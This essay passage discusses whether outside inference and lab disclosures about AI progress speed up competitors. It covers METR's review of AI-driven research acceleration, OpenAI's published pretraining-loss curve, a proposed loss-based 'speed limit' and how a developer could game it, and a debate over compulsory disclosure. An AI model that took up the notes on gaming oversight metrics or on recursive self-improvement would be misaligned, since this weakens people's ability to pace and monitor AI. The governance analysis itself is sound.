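Suppose that a correct guess, published a month after o1, would have saved a competitor three months, and that a wrong one would have wasted one month. If the chance of being right is $c$, a competitor that follows the guess gains on average

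$$3c - (1 - c) = 4c - 1 \text{ months}$$

The expected time saved is positive only if $c$, the chance that the guess is right, is above 25%. A confident guesser who is right one time in five slows her readers down by about six days. These figures are illustrative, and a well-run lab would run a small test before spending a month on a guess. As leogao argued against Leake, knowledge of which ideas are correct is scarce. DeepSeek supplied that knowledge by running the experiment and publishing the results, so a few months after o1, an essayist who explained reasoning models was again mostly repeating public information.

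### A lag of about four months

Epoch estimated in 2026 that the best open models, those whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months on average. This puts a rough limit on the harm an outsider can do by revealing how a released model works, and any further harm has to come from persuasion. If an open developer will match the model in four months and publish the method, an outsider who infers the method immediately can speed up a competitor by four months at most, and by less if she takes time to work it out.

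The limit is only rough. An open model can match a closed one's scores through a different method, or through distillation, without anyone learning the original method. Developers can also publish a model's parameters but withhold the training data and much of the method.

The estimate also doesn't apply to models that the labs haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported for Axios on the worries of more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises that report, the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. If so, open developers are more than four months behind the labs' best models. Competitors can't be persuaded by a product they have never seen, so a leak or a good inference about an unreleased model could have much more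 effect than another essay about a released one.

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

In September 2026 the labs began to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's post "Research acceleration" reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published the post on the same Sunday as an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that nobody had solved alignment well enough to go on at full speed.

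Neither figure would help a rival build anything. Google can count its own agents' workdays, so it learns from OpenAI's ratio mainly whether it is ahead or behind. The public learned much more, because it had no way to obtain such figures itself. But so did slower competitors. A company that had held back because it couldn't hire enough researchers might conclude that agents would do the work instead.

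From August to October 2026, METR, the testing organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and forecasts of future models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's main conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

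Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to a German translation of METR's summary in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published on uncutnews.ch, which isn't otherwise a strong source, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could advance other developers. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

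One of the redacted parts analyzed the bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. A rival could use that analysis to choose which problems to work on, and a regulator needs it to help judge whether the acceleration will continue. Neither could read it, and outside discussion cannot replace it. Outsiders could discuss only the conclusion, and some went well beyond it. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away.

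The report surprised informed people. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one well-known forecaster had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. Anyone who measured only released models could have missed the change, because much of the evidence came from internal ones. So by 2026 even careful outsiders were learning something from the labs' disclosures they had failed to infer.

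### OpenAI's loss curve

The clearest reversal of the trend towards secrecy came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. He wrote that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern. He wanted labs to agree on a loss that none of them would go below until they could understand and monitor their models better. Labs usually keep such figures secret from competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

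The loss is the same quantity Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) of 2.7, like guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. These losses were measured on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they aren't comparable with the losses of Chinchilla or GPT-3.

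Outsiders responded within days with all three kinds of work. Newspapers repeated the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, extended them by fitting two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.70, so this calculation is considerably more alarming than the figures it was based on. Any competitor could also have done it quickly.

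In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) inferred the cause of the bend from public information and thought METR should have considered it. gw's explanation was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem early in 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the spare compute it had built up. OpenAI's explanation was similar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the company credits mainly long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly automation.

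The explanation for the bend in the curve affects how much harm the discussion does. If AI-led research caused it, every rival has a new reason to automate its own research, but they have less reason to hurry if OpenAI was only catching up on delayed work. gw gave the second, duller explanation, which may have made the disclosure less exciting to a competitor. Ord went further and wondered whether the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubted this, though OpenAI had admitted that its sample of code was small.

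The curve can also be used to check Ord's earlier work. In 2025 he treated pretraining as stalled, and OpenAI's figures support this for the period he was describing, since GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure. He also suggested that labs might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. A few months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster than at any time in the published record, so a slower competitor that had decided against pretraining because of his analysis would have done so at a bad time.

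That competitor might now change its mind, which is probably the main way OpenAI's disclosure could speed others up. The disclosure contains no recipe, but it is strong evidence that pretraining is worth investing in again. Raschka (2026) put that conclusion in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, on the day OpenAI published, and welcomed the company's transparency as great and rare. An executive who reads only headlines would get the point sooner from him than from Pachocki. But Altman had called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, so she would soon have heard about it anyway.

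The leading labs soon responded with their own figures. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same code, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI had let Microsoft use the test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, shared Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Before that, one commenter had suspected that the figures were among those Anthropic had redacted from METR's report, and argued that OpenAI's release showed they couldn't be very commercially sensitive. If he was right about the redaction, an outsider who inferred the figures in late November would have had them less than two weeks before Anthropic published them.

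Outsiders also criticized the proposed limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. A developer could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly. Kaplan pointed out that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. A regulator deciding whether to adopt the limit needs to know about these criticisms, which are almost no help to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

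### Would compulsory disclosure speed up rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to reveal. Under a stronger proposal, debated online in 2025, labs would release their most important internal measurements, let employees describe how they use unreleased models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models.

A critic objected that this would greatly speed up other developers, who could see which research directions were working, raise very large investments more easily, and distil the models. This is the same worry people have about outside commentators, but it is stronger when applied to the labs, because a lab's own measurements are more credible than an essay and contain more new information.

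The proposal's author once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. The author noted that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another defender granted that a single company has good reasons not to disclose alone, but asked what would happen if every American lab had to disclose. The answer depends on whether a closer race would make the labs spend less on safety, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of involving people outside the companies. This defender thought that the industry and its investors basically knew what was happening already, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype because they had no credible source.

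The critic accepted much of this but added that companies might invest less in research if they had to share the results, which would slow the field down. The critic also thought it might be better for information to flow only from reckless companies to careful ones, which a rule that applied to everybody couldn't arrange. The critic estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

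The defender's answer assumes, like the case for outside commentators, that the people who could do harm with the information already have it. This assumption is more convincing for Google than for a government that has not yet decided to build large models. Such a government lacks the insiders' knowledge, and a credible source that stops the public from dismissing AI as hype will have the same effect on its ministers.
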